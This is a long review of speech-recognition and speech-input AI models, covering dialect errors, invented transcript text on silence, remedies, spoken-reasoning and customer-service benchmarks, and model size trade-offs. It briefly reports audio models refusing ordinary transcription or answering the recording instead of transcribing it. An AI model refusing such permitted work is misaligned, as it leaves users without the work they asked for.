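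Dialects can be as difficult as background talk. The eleven systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested had WERs of 2.6% to 14.3% on Modern Standard Arabic read by Egyptian speakers, 27.7% to 39.1% on Saudi dialects, and 48.8% to 61.8% on Emirati Arabic. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so some of the counted errors are probably legitimate variants. Each set has only 20 clips, but 14 of the Emirati clips had a WER above 30% with every system, so a user with this dialect would gain little by changing products. On Urdu, Qwen3-ASR often used the wrong script, writing 17 of 20 clips mostly in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, although the researchers had selected Urdu.

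### Text that nobody spoke

Some transcripts contain whole sentences that are not in the recording, an error called hallucination. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) traces it to the decoder, which predicts each token from both the audio and its own earlier text. Unlike clear speech, silence or noise rules out almost no tokens, so the prediction depends mainly on which text was common in training, such as "thank you for watching" at the end of a video. Once the decoder has produced one such word, it predicts later words that fit it, which results in a fluent sentence.

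The decoder has to stop immediately to produce an empty transcript, but its training includes few examples of this because developers normally cut recordings down to the parts that contain speech. Zolkepli searched transcripts of two collections of online audio for invented or endlessly repeated text. The failure rate was 0.41% in GigaSpeech, which consists of segments cut to speech, and 54.7% in AudioSet, which is uncut. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that the internal states of Whisper's decoder clearly separate speech from other sound, even though the model transcribes both with confidence, so a lack of information does not explain the problem.

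*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of the problem, tested OpenAI's Whisper service in spring 2023 on 13,140 short segments from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed every segment twice and looked for cases where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said. Manual review confirmed invented text in 187 segments, and on average 1.4% of transcripts contained some. The method missed any invention that was identical both times, so the true rate was probably higher. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, false details about a person's relationships or health, or links to websites.

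The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Pauses seem to account for much of the difference. Recordings of people with aphasia were silent for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% for the other group. In a statistical model that controlled for several factors, longer silences and more words predicted invented text, while aphasia itself was no longer significant at the 5% level. Koenecke and colleagues therefore suspect that other people who speak haltingly, such as the very old or those using a second language, face the same risk.

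These rates are out of date. When the researchers repeated the test in December 2023, Whisper still produced invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments, nine of them from people with aphasia. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced none on the same segments, so the researchers called the problem specific to OpenAI. But they had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison would miss any recordings on which only the other services fail.

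Later tests found invented text in other companies' models. In *MECAT* (2025), the 7B version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni described a silent clip as someone saying "I'm going to go ahead and do that", while Gemini 2.5 Flash reported no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about whispered speech, tested models on noise recordings whose correct transcript is empty. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for 25.2% of them and FunASR for 29.3%. Newer hosted services do better on simple cases. Mansoor and colleagues tested three OpenAI services on ten clips without speech. The older Whisper-1 returned text for all ten, while GPT-Live-Transcribe and the streaming version of Whisper returned text for none.

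Estimates of how often a model invents text vary widely. For Whisper Large v3 on audio without speech, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% from earlier work, while Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). Zolkepli tested 42 clips of quiet room sound and found words in 61.9% of the transcripts. That rate rises to 100% if a lone full stop counts as invented text. The type of sound and the definition of an error can change the result more than the choice of model does.

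### Answering, tidying and skipping

A model trained to respond to requests may respond to the recording instead of transcribing it. Allauzen, Bagby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)*, found no prompt that consistently got GPT-4o-mini-audio to produce transcripts. The model added comments, answered questions in the recording or refused the task, and the team reported "fail" instead of a word error rate. Text models have the same weakness. In an example from *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025), a language model asked to correct the transcript "where is the nist hotel" replied that it could not answer the question. *DirectSpeech2LLM* (2026) describes a research model that sometimes translated speech when its task was to repeat it.

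AfriVox also includes examples of language models paraphrasing or summarising what a speaker said, but does not report how often this happened. Mansoor and colleagues tested optional settings that remove fillers, repetitions and false starts. They compared transcripts of 73 English messages, read by one person in a quiet room, with both the script and the words actually spoken. Gemini's clean-up setting lowered the WER against the script from 6.9% to 3.9%. Against the spoken words, the WER was 3.7% without the setting and 4.6% with it, a difference that may be due to chance. The setting therefore suits someone writing an email better than someone who needs a record of an interview. ElevenLabs' equivalent also improved English transcription, but it raised the WER on Saudi Arabic from 34.8% to 66.0%.

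Systems can also skip whole passages, especially when a speaker changes language. Mansoor and colleagues made 100 recordings, each joining an English clip to one in another language. With only English selected, Gemini, Deepgram and a self-hosted version of Whisper lost the other language in 86% to 99% of recordings. With both languages selected, they still lost it in 33% to 46%. GPT-Live-Transcribe lost one of the two languages in 6% or 7%, whatever the setting. Natural conversations switch languages less abruptly, so these rates may not apply there. Pauses may also lead to omissions. In *AHELM* (2025), GPT-4o Transcribe often left out parts of sitcom dialogue with long pauses, while the older Whisper-1 transcribed all of it.

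### From a transcript to a medical record

One recording in *Careless Whisper* shows how an invented sentence could enter a patient's file. The speaker recalled that their wife had made a doctor's appointment because the speaker kept insisting that nothing was wrong. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a remark that someone had "quite a handicap" and a question about what kind. The addition is grammatical and fits the subject, so a doctor reading the transcript or a text model summarising the visit could treat it as part of the patient's history.

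The recording was a research interview, so this error did not reach a real file. According to Healthcare Brew (2024), such errors could make assessment records inaccurate for patients with irregular speech. Koenecke and colleagues raise similar concerns about courtroom transcripts and prison phone calls, where an invented violent phrase could count against a defendant. They contrast such inventions with ordinary mistakes. A reader who sees "orchestra violence" can guess that the speaker said "violins", but an invented sentence gives no clue to what the speaker said.

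Ordinary errors are dangerous too when they affect a dose or a name. In *AfriVox-v2*, even Sahara-v2 had a WER of 20.3% on sentences containing numbers and 23.1% on sentences containing names. In the English test by Mansoor and colleagues, Deepgram got names right 9.7 percentage points less often than other words, but this added only about 0.2 points to its WER because names made up just 183 of the 10,776 words.

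### Remedies and their side effects

The most common defence against invented text is a voice activity detector, a small program that finds speech and can discard everything else before the recogniser receives it. Mansoor and colleagues tested two detectors, Silero and TEN, with their own installation of Whisper. Both reduced the text Whisper produced from silent clips, but Silero also discarded much whispered speech. Among 107 speakers whispering the same passage, Whisper's WER was 11.5% when it received all of the audio, 14.4% when TEN filtered the audio first, and 38.3% when Silero did.

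Other remedies change the recogniser itself. One is fine-tuning, or further training, on recordings without speech. Zolkepli examined a Malay version of Whisper trained partly in this way, which wrote words for only 16.7% of silent clips. However, it had learned to write less in general, and recovered just 41.1% of short phrases that people actually said, compared with 69.8% for the original model. Zolkepli therefore added synthetic recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to invent, so that the model would have to use the sound to decide whether to write them. Aparin and colleagues instead adjusted the model's internal activity while it ran, leaving its parameters unchanged.

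| Remedy for Whisper Large v3 | Text on audio without speech | Effect on real speech |
|---|---|---|
| Silero discards silence | from 6 of 10 clips to 0 | WER on 16 whispered messages rises from 10.1% to 51.4% |
| TEN discards silence | from 6 of 10 clips to 2 | WER on the same messages rises from 10.2% to 10.7% |
| Fine-tuning on silence and spoken phrases | from 61.9% to 2.4% of clips | Recovery of short phrases rises from 69.8% to 82.7% |
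| Adjusting internal activity | from 86.9% to 27.3% of clips | WER rises slightly |

The fine-tuned model did less well on real recordings without voices, where it still wrote words 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9%. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports cutting invented text on non-speech audio by more than 80% with no loss of accuracy. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) takes the simpler approach of listing commonly invented phrases for software to delete from finished transcripts. Such a filter may also delete "thank you for watching" when a speaker really says it.

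Fine-tuning on speech in under-represented languages greatly reduces transcription errors in those languages. Awobade, Sanni and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni on about 280 hours each of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. The model's word error rate fell from 126.8% to 50.5% in Hausa, from 198.7% to 42.4% in Igbo and from 120.8% to 71.3% in Yoruba. The test recordings came from the same collection as the training data, which probably made the task easier. Even so, the fine-tuned model outperformed MMS, an older dedicated speech recogniser from Meta, only in Igbo.

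A system could also warn users when a transcript is likely to be wrong, but asking the model to predict this doesn't work well. Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, found that Qwen2-Audio usually predicted a reliable transcript, even for recordings that it then got badly wrong. The researchers compared ways to sort recordings into four classes, from no errors to a WER above 30%, using macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight. The probabilities that the model assigned to its own words scored 66%. A small predictor attached to the audio encoder scored 81%, and 78% on unfamiliar voices and noises. The predictor runs before the model answers, so a voice assistant could ask the user to repeat the question. The tests used read speech with added noise, music and echo, so the predictor may not recognise errors caused by an accent or a speech disorder.

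Human review is the remaining safeguard, and researchers disagree about how much it helps. *Calm-Whisper* assumes that reviewers can recognise most text invented during speech. Koenecke and colleagues found such text by hand, but they had accurate human transcripts to compare it with. Someone checking a clinic's notes may have only the machine transcript. Transcribing a recording twice can expose inventions that change between attempts, but it is less useful for omissions. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, two AssemblyAI models each cut off the last three or more words of 4 out of 16 whispered messages. A shortened message can still read as complete, so a reviewer would have to listen to the recording to notice what is missing.

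## How much do the models understand beyond transcription?

The best speech-input models of late 2026 answer almost every short spoken logic puzzle correctly but fail about one in six simulated customer-service calls. How well they understand tone of voice is much less certain, because the best-known benchmarks hardly test it.

"Understanding" covers four abilities that need separate tests.

| Ability | Example task | What the answer depends on |
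|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about what was said | Say what the speakers in a recorded meeting decided | The words |
| Reasoning over a spoken problem | Ten steps, turn around, four steps, six steps: are you back at the start? | The words and several steps of inference |
| Interpreting paralinguistic information | Tell whether a caller who says "that's just great" is pleased or annoyed | The voice |
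| Carrying out a spoken request with tools | Book a dental check-up for Tuesday at 9:30, or the earliest free morning | The words and correct use of a booking system |

Paralinguistic information is what a voice conveys besides words, such as emotion, age or accent. A perfect transcript would be enough for the other three tasks, so a high score on them doesn't show that a model used any paralinguistic information.

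### Voxtral and its competitors in 2025

As a baseline, *Voxtral* (July 2025) compares Voxtral Small with two commercial models, GPT-4o mini Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for translation, which is scored in BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference translation. The BLEU scores are averages over German, Spanish, French and Italian.

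| Test | GPT-4o mini Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama QA (general knowledge) | 74.3 | 66.3 | 71.7 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 83.7 | 94.7 | 88.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 72.6 | 84.8 | 74.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 83.7 | 83.9 | 79.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.8 | 94.2 | 89.7 |
| Questions about longer recordings | 80.0 | 88.6 | 86.6 |
| Translation from English | 42.8 | 43.0 | 46.0 |
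| Translation into English | 45.8 | 36.5 | 51.0 |

Gemini led on five of the six question-answering tests, while Voxtral had the best translation score in all eight directions. Gemini's BLEU score for translation into English was below even Whisper's 39.9. BLEU penalises correct translations that are worded differently from the reference, so phrasing may explain some of that deficit.

Most of these questions were originally text. For MMLU, TriviaQA and GSM8K, Mistral used a text model to discard anything that couldn't be said aloud, such as tables and long code, and to rewrite symbols as words. A speech synthesiser then read the questions in many voices. The OpenBookQA questions come from VoiceBench, a 2024 benchmark that judges voice assistants by the text of their answers. The longer recordings, of up to 19 minutes, are real, but the language model that judged the answers was given only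 a transcript. So none of the question-answering scores in the table depends on accents, noise and tone the way an ordinary conversation does.

Mistral also trained Voxtral on function calling, in which a model issues a structured command to another program. The paper lists function calling among the abilities tested but gives no score. The closest substitute is a later test of related live models by Artificial Analysis. GPT Realtime Mini from October 2025 completed 15.1% of the customer-service tasks in that test, and a December 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 22.8%.

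### Results in December 2026

Those two results come from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. By early December, it also included Gemini 4 Live, which Li and Crew (2026) announced on 2 December in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*. The table shows a selection from the leaderboard. The first four number columns are in per cent or points out of 100, and a dash means that the leaderboard has no result.

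| Model | Index | Spoken reasoning | Customer-service tasks | Success in live calls | Preference (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 90.1 | 99.5 | 82.8 | 93.0 | 1051 |
| Phonic 1 (High) | 88.9 | 98.9 | 79.9 | 93.8 | 1014 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 85.5 | 98.5 | 71.6 | 94.8 | 1062 |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 84.7 | 98.3 | 75.0 | 90.8 | 949 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 83.3 | 90.1 | 74.5 | 88.3 | 984 |
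| GPT-Live-1 with Sol | 82.5 | 89.0 | 59.3 | 90.2 | 1001 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 79.1 | 97.7 | 68.6 | 86.0 | 927 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 76.0 | 91.7 | 30.1 | 94.6 | 1063 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal | 62.8 | 71.3 | 26.2 | 74.1 | 1078 |
| Step-Audio R1.1 (open-weight) | – | 97.6 | – | – | – |

The reasoning column shows scores on Big Bench Audio, which Artificial Analysis released in December 2024 to test whether replacing a cascade with a single speech model reduces accuracy, according to Hugging Face's *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024). It has 1,000 questions in synthetic voices, divided equally among four kinds: judging whether an argument is valid, following directions, counting objects, and working out who is lying. All but the counting questions have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed on those and got every counting question wrong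 would average 37.5%.

By that standard, GPT-4o's audio version was not far above guessing, at 54.3%. The research model Moshi scored 4.4%, meaning it usually gave no usable answer. The highest scores now are 99.8% for Ming-3.0-audio-flash and 99.7% for StepAudio 3 Realtime. The open-weight Step-Audio R1.1 is only 19 questions behind Phonic 1.1. The leaders' scores are now too close for the test to separate them, and the leaderboard has no results for Step-Audio R1.1 on the harder tasks that could still do so.

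OpenAI's own figures for GPT-Live are less useful for comparison because they only measure it against Advanced Voice Mode, an older OpenAI product. At launch, OpenAI reported gains over that product in expert-level science questions, web research and telephone support. *One model talks another one thinks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that the largest gains came on tasks that GPT-Live passed to GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-Live-1, but ChatGPT has also had a newer generation, GPT-Live-1.1, since October, according to LLM Reference's *GPT-Live Models by OpenAI*.

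### The same question, written and spoken

Many models do worse on spoken questions than on the same questions in writing. This is the capability side of the modality gap, the difference in a model's behaviour when the same content arrives as speech rather than text. In *VoiceAssistant-Eval*, a benchmark submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered 59.2% of questions about images correctly when the questions were written and 42.9% when they were spoken.

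Poor audio probably explains little of this 16-point drop, because the benchmark's developers transcribed their synthetic recordings with Whisper and kept only those with the lowest word error rates. The wording of the questions may matter more. To make them speakable, a text model changed "$31,000" to "thirty-one thousand dollars" and wrote out formulas in words. Language models are trained on far more formulas in written notation than in spoken form, so the spoken version may be harder even when the model recognizes every word.

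Training is another likely cause. Voxtral could barely answer spoken questions until Mistral added continuation exercises to its transcription training, so transcribing a question and answering it are evidently separate skills.

Preference training had a smaller and less certain effect. According to *Voxtral*, online preference training raised Voxtral Small's score on questions about longer recordings from 86.6% to 88.3%, but the result varied by one to two points between repeated judgments. It also raised the model's word error rate on short English clips from 6.31% to 6.50%, so Mistral released Voxtral Small without it. Mistral kept it for the smaller Voxtral Mini, which showed no such increase in errors.

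Letting a model reason before it speaks has helped far more. Several commercial models have a setting for how much they reason, and Artificial Analysis tested them at the lowest and highest settings. The delay is the average time until the first sound of the answer.

| Model | Spoken reasoning, minimal setting | Spoken reasoning, high setting | Delay, minimal to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 71.8% | 96.6% | 1.12 to 1.14 s |
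| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 86.8% | 95.8% | 0.97 to 1.21 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 71.3% | 96.6% | 0.96 to 2.99 s |

The two settings use the same model and the same recordings, so mishearing cannot explain why the minimal versions did worse. They had the same information but did not reason through it. For Gemini 3.1, the extra reasoning added two seconds of silence, but this delay has since shrunk. McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, reports that Google's newest model responds more than three times as fast as before. Artificial Analysis measured a response time of 0.39 seconds, compared with 1.35 for Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, and the new model's reasoning score is slightly higher.

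On puzzles of this kind, the leading models do almost as well with spoken questions as with written ones. A model that answers 99.5% of the spoken questions correctly could gain at most half a percentage point from reading them. The questions were short and in clear synthetic English, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would handle a long technical question from someone with a strong accent on a bad phone line.

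Delegation to a second model should also reduce the gap, because that model works in text, but the results for GPT-Live-1 are mixed. It scored 90.1% on spoken reasoning when paired with GPT-6 Astra and 89.0% with Sol, a cheaper model on a lower reasoning setting. GPT-Realtime-2, which reasons without a second model, scored 96.6%. If the second model caused most of the errors, switching from Astra to Sol should have lowered the score by more than 1.1 points. The errors more likely arise in the voice model, which may answer a puzzle itself when it should delegate, or may pass on an incomplete question.

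### Tone or words?

A model can receive a speaker's voice and still base its answer on the words alone. Ordinary recordings are a poor test of this because tone and words usually agree. Someone who says "I'm thrilled" usually sounds thrilled, so a cascade that reads only the transcript would also identify the emotion. Recordings in which tone and words conflict, such as sarcastic remarks, can show whether a model uses the voice. A transcript-only cascade should get these wrong, so whatever a speech-input model scores above it comes from the voice.

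On less carefully chosen recordings, the words alone seem to determine the answer in most cases. In Billa's sentiment test, Gemini 2.0 Flash barely beat the best cascade in quiet conditions and lost to it in noise. That model is now old, but newer models' high reasoning scores are not evidence that they have improved at this.

Common training and testing methods do little to reward a model for using tone. Mistral used transcripts to prepare and rank Voxtral's training answers, and to judge its answers about longer recordings. The customer-service test on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard has a similar limitation. *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes the test's first version, which included a simulated caller who sounds tense and impatient. But a model passed if it left the customer's records in the right state, and the simulated caller received the model's replies as text.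 A model that missed the caller's irritation and answered in a cheerful voice could still get full marks.

Live conversations with people could reveal more, since a person may dislike a reply in the wrong tone. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, an earlier snapshot of such a test, a cascade from ElevenLabs ranked fifth of 21 systems for preference. It scored 937 and GPT-Realtime-2 (High) scored 914, but their margins of error, nearly 30 points each way, overlap. The company names the cascade's text model as Gemini 2.5 Flash on one page and GPT-4o mini on another, but either model would receive only words. Losing the caller's tone apparently matters little when the caller is ordering a pizza or asking about a pool's opening hours. The result might be different for a conversation with a distressed person, but the published examples include none.

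Some benchmarks score tone separately. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) tests multi-turn conversations on the meaning of the words, paralinguistic information, and other sounds. People and language models both judge the replies, choosing the better of two and scoring each against detailed criteria. The human and model judgments differed significantly, so an automated judge's score for tone needs checking against human listeners before anyone relies on it.

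*VoiceAssistant-Eval* points to a more general weakness in listening. Of the 22 models in its main comparison, 20 scored higher on speaking tasks than on listening tasks, which cover speech, music and everyday sounds. Step-Audio-2-mini had the best overall score but only 40.1% on listening, partly because of the music questions. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Carrying out spoken requests

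Using tools by voice combines several of the difficulties described so far. In a demonstration of Mistral's *Voxtral 3*, a caller asks an agent to book an appointment from a French referral letter. She starts to give the wrong number for the letter, then corrects herself. The agent uses the corrected number to retrieve the letter, where one wrong digit would have brought up the wrong letter or none. It then translates the letter's request for a dermatologist's opinion, finds a free slot and books it after she agrees.

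The agent also appears to make a mistake in the demonstration. The letter ends with the name of a Dr Martin and a clinic, as a signature would, but the agent tells the caller that Dr Martin is the dermatologist who will see her. The booking still goes through, so an evaluator who checked only the booking would count the call as a success.

Voxtral 3 is a cascade, with separate models for recognising and producing speech, so carrying out requests doesn't require a single model that hears the caller. It still requires accuracy over many steps. The customer-service column in the table above shows results for τ-Voice 2.0, a test by the company Sierra with 150 tasks in English, such as changing a flight within an airline's rules, returning a purchase or solving a telephone fault. GPT-5.5 plays the customer, and a synthesiser speaks its lines in one of two voices. The tested model has up to 40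 minutes per call and must leave the business's database in exactly the right state. Some tasks also check what it told the customer.

Scores have risen from 15–23% for the late-2025 models mentioned above to 82.8% for Phonic 1.1. Delegation seems to help much more here than on puzzles. GPT-Live-1 completed 74.5% of tasks when it delegated to Astra, compared with 45.7% for GPT-Realtime-2.1 on its high setting, and replacing Astra with Sol lowered the score by 15 points. The conditions were not quite equal, because GPT-Live-1 received extra instructions to hand reasoning and tool calls to its second model, and its simulated caller ran in a different mode. Both are Sierra's defaults for GPT-Live-1.

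The Speech Agent Arena uses people instead of a simulated customer (Artificial Analysis, *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena*, August 2026). Paid participants complete the same task with two unnamed systems and then choose the one they prefer. In the 15 of 35 scenarios that require tools, Artificial Analysis also checks whether the model made the correct final tool call, such as placing the right order.

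The two tests rank Google's September models in opposite ways. Fortin and Schaeff (2026), in *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe*, presented an ordinary version of Gemini 3.8 Live and one with "Extended Thinking". The ordinary version succeeded in 94.6% of live calls but only 30.1% of the τ-Voice tasks, while the Extended Thinking version succeeded in 86.0% and 68.6%. Extra reasoning doesn't help with booking a dentist, and may do harm, because the task takes few steps, whereas applying an airline's rules takes many. A business would therefore learn little about one kind of work from a model's score on the other.

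Participants could not always tell whether the model had done what they asked. Artificial Analysis found conversations that sounded successful even though the necessary tool call had failed. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal was the most popular model in both August and December, but it fails about a quarter of its tasks. Its users may end a call satisfied and learn only later that a task, such as booking an appointment, was not completed.

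Artificial Analysis also has a test, τ-Entity, for details that have to be exact. The model phones a simulated customer to collect one missing item, such as an email address or the name of a medicine, and can ask the customer to repeat or spell it. It makes the same call with ordinary sound, with heavy line noise and with strong speech effects, and gets credit only if it records the item correctly all three times. Transcription is weakest on names and numbers, so this test is a better guide to telephone work than an average over whole sentences.

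### What the Speech to Speech Index averages

The first number column in the table is Artificial Analysis' Speech to Speech Index. It gives equal weight to four results:

Index = (spoken reasoning + τ-Voice + success in live calls + Arena Score) / 4

The Arena Score converts a model's preference rating into a percentage. The rating is an Elo score, a scale from chess on which the difference between two players predicts how often one beats the other. The conversion estimates how often people would prefer the model to an imaginary opponent rated 800:

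Arena Score = 100 / (1 + 10^((800 − Elo) / 400))

Phonic 1.1 leads the index but ranks fifth for preference among the models on Artificial Analysis' own leaderboard. Its predecessor, Phonic 1, is second on the index and sixth for preference. The most preferred model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal, scores only 62.8 on the index. At current ratings, its Arena Score would be 83.2 and Phonic 1.1's would be 80.9. Gemini's lead there adds about 0.6 points on the index, while Phonic 1.1's lead on τ-Voice adds 14. The four parts of the index have equal weights, but τ-Voice has more influence than Arena Score because its scores are spread much more widely.

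The difference in preference is also small. Ratings of 1078 and 1051 mean people would choose the Gemini model over Phonic 1.1 about 54% of the time. With margins of error like those in the earlier snapshot, the order of the two could be due to chance. The index therefore does not hide a model that people dislike, but it also doesn't show what each model is good at. A model with a low score can be pleasant to talk to but often fail to make the booking.

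The reasons people prefer one model to another are also unclear. In August, Artificial Analysis observed that preference generally rose as response times fell. The December figures fit this pattern less well. Gemini 4 Live takes 0.39 seconds to respond and has a rating of 949, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Live High takes 2.99 seconds and has a rating of 1063. However, the company measures these delays on logic puzzles, and a model that reasons for three seconds about a puzzle may answer a question about yoga classes immediately.

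Scores on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index are hard to compare over time because the index has changed twice. At its launch in June, it had three parts, including conversational dynamics, which covers pauses, turn-taking and interruptions. GPT-Realtime-2 (High) led with 77.2. In August the company added preference, then replaced conversational dynamics, which no longer separated the leading products well, with success in live calls. OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, but on the subset that Artificial Analysis uses, GPT-Live-1 with Astra scored 94.9% and GPT-Realtime-2.1 (High) scored 95.7%.

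The lead also changes quickly. In mid-September, Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking led GPT-Live-1 with Astra by 82.6 to 81.5 (Blake, 2026, *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI*). A month later, Grok Voice 3.0 had overtaken both Google and OpenAI (Riley, 2026, *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google*). By December, GPT-Live-1 with Astra led the same Gemini model by 83.3 to 79.1. A likely reason for the reversal is a new version of τ-Voice, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones.

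A reader also cannot fully reconstruct the index from the published parts. With its current preference rating, GPT-Live-1 with Sol should have about 79 points, but the leaderboard lists it at 82.5. The index uses a rating frozen when each model first qualified, but that would explain the difference only if the frozen rating were about 1213, far above that of any model listed. At least one other part of the score must therefore come from a different test run. A gap of two or three points is a weak reason to choose one model over another, and the leaderboard's separate columns are a better guide to what a product will do well.

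## What does a larger model gain, and what does it cost?

Larger models transcribe clear speech only slightly better than smaller ones, but they answer spoken questions much better. Voxtral Small has five times as many parameters as Voxtral Mini. In Mistral's tests, Small makes about one fewer error per 200 words of English and scores 74% on spoken exam questions, compared with 48% for Mini. The extra size is therefore more useful for a voice assistant than for a dictation program.

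### What changes from one tier to the next

A model tier is one of several sizes or price levels at which a developer offers a model. The table gives parameter counts from *Voxtral*, in billions, to show which parts of the larger model account for its extra size.

| Component | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Adapter | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Text embeddings | 0.40 | 0.67 |
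| Language model | 3.6 | 22.9 |
| Total | 4.7 | 24.3 |

Both sizes use the same encoder design and differ almost entirely in the language model. In other families, the sizes differ in other components. NVIDIA's Parakeet CTC has almost no decoder, so most of the added size in its larger version is in the encoder. OpenAI made Whisper Large v3 Turbo by cutting the decoder from 32 layers to four and keeping the encoder.

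Voxtral Small does about four times as much arithmetic as Voxtral Mini to process a second of speech, not counting the work of generating output. This estimate assumes that each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication for every vector that passes through its component. The encoder produces 50 vectors per second of audio, which takes 32 billion multiplications in either size. The language model receives 12.5 vectors per second, which adds 45 billion multiplications in Mini and 286 billion in Small.

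Memory use grows with the total number of parameters. At the usual precision each parameter takes two bytes, so the parameters alone fill 9.4 GB in Mini and 48.6 GB in Small. Mistral's *Voxtral Mini 1.0 (3B)* lists a requirement of about 9.5 GB of graphics memory, and its *Voxtral Small 1.0 (24B)* lists about 55 GB. Mini fits on a good gaming card, but Small needs data-centre hardware, and Mistral's example command splits it across two processors.

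Users wait longer for a larger model. On Mistral's own service, Artificial Analysis measured the newer Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 at 48.5 times the speed of the recording and Mini Transcribe 3 at 83.1 times. At those speeds, Small transcribes an hour-long meeting in 74 seconds and Mini in 43.

### Small gains in transcription

The table compares the word error rates (WERs), in per cent, of larger and smaller models from the same family. The first three rows use Open ASR Leaderboard results from Srivastav and colleagues. The Voxtral row uses Mistral's own set of English recordings.

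| Family | Sizes | WER, larger | WER, smaller | Speed advantage of the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Speech 3.3 | 8B and 2B | 5.76 | 6.00 | 1.9 times |
| Whisper Large v3 | full and Turbo | 7.44 | 7.83 | 1.4 times |
| Parakeet CTC, long recordings | 1.1B and 0.6B | 12.9 | 13.7 | 1.6 times |
| Voxtral | Small and Mini | 6.31 | 6.79 | – |

In each family, the larger model makes 4% to 7% fewer errors. Quadrupling Granite's parameters prevents between two and three errors per thousand words and nearly doubles the processing time.

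A newer design or better training can reduce errors more than a larger size does. IBM's later Granite Speech 4.0 has only one billion parameters, but its WER of 5.52% is lower than the 8B model's. Its improvement over the old 2B model is twice what quadrupling the size achieved. The leaderboard doesn't show how much of the gain came from better data and how much from a better design, and some may come from fitting the benchmark more closely. But Voxtral shows the same pattern on Artificial Analysis' test, a large part of which is private. Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3, with about four billion parameters, has a WER of 2.2%, against 2.8% for the 24-billion-parameter Voxtral Small of 2025.

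Mistral also trained a transcription-only version of the original Mini. Its WERs, again in per cent, show how much of Small's advantage depends on size.

| Test | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Mini Transcribe | Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short English clips | 6.79 | 6.43 | 6.31 |
| Ten-minute pieces of earnings calls | 10.73 | 10.85 | 11.02 |
| FLEURS, nine languages | 7.08 | 5.54 | 5.11 |
| Arabic only (part of FLEURS) | 25.40 | 14.64 | 13.44 |

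Specialised training closed about three quarters of the gap between Mini and Small on short English clips and on the nine languages, without increasing the model's size. However, a model trained this way can barely answer spoken questions. On earnings calls there was no gap to close, because Small did slightly worse than Mini.

With the third generation, Mistral specialised both sizes, and their error rates are now very close. Over 45 languages, Mistral reports WERs of about 4.0% for Small and 4.5% for Mini. In a test that also counts words assigned to the wrong speaker, the error rates are 18.4% and 18.6%. The larger model still adds knowledge of particular words. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3* reports that starting from a larger text model improved the transcription of medicines, places and well-known people, but gives no figures for the improvement. Such words are too rare to change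 an average much, though a hospital might still pay for the larger model because of them.

### Large gains in answering

The two original Voxtral models differ much more when they have to answer. Scores are per cent accuracy, except for translation, which is scored in BLEU points averaged over four languages.

| Test | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 59.6 | 88.4 | 28.8 |
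| MMLU (exam questions) | 47.6 | 74.3 | 26.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 54.9 | 79.4 | 24.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.6 | 89.7 | 18.1 |
| Llama QA (general knowledge) | 54.3 | 71.7 | 17.4 |
| Translation from English | 39.3 | 46.0 | 6.7 |
| Translation into English | 45.1 | 51.0 | 5.9 |
| Questions about longer recordings | 85.6 | 86.6 | 1.0 |

The larger model helps most with questions that require facts not in the recording. Mini does almost as well when the recording contains the answer, as with a question about what a meeting decided, but it gets general science questions wrong more than three times as often.

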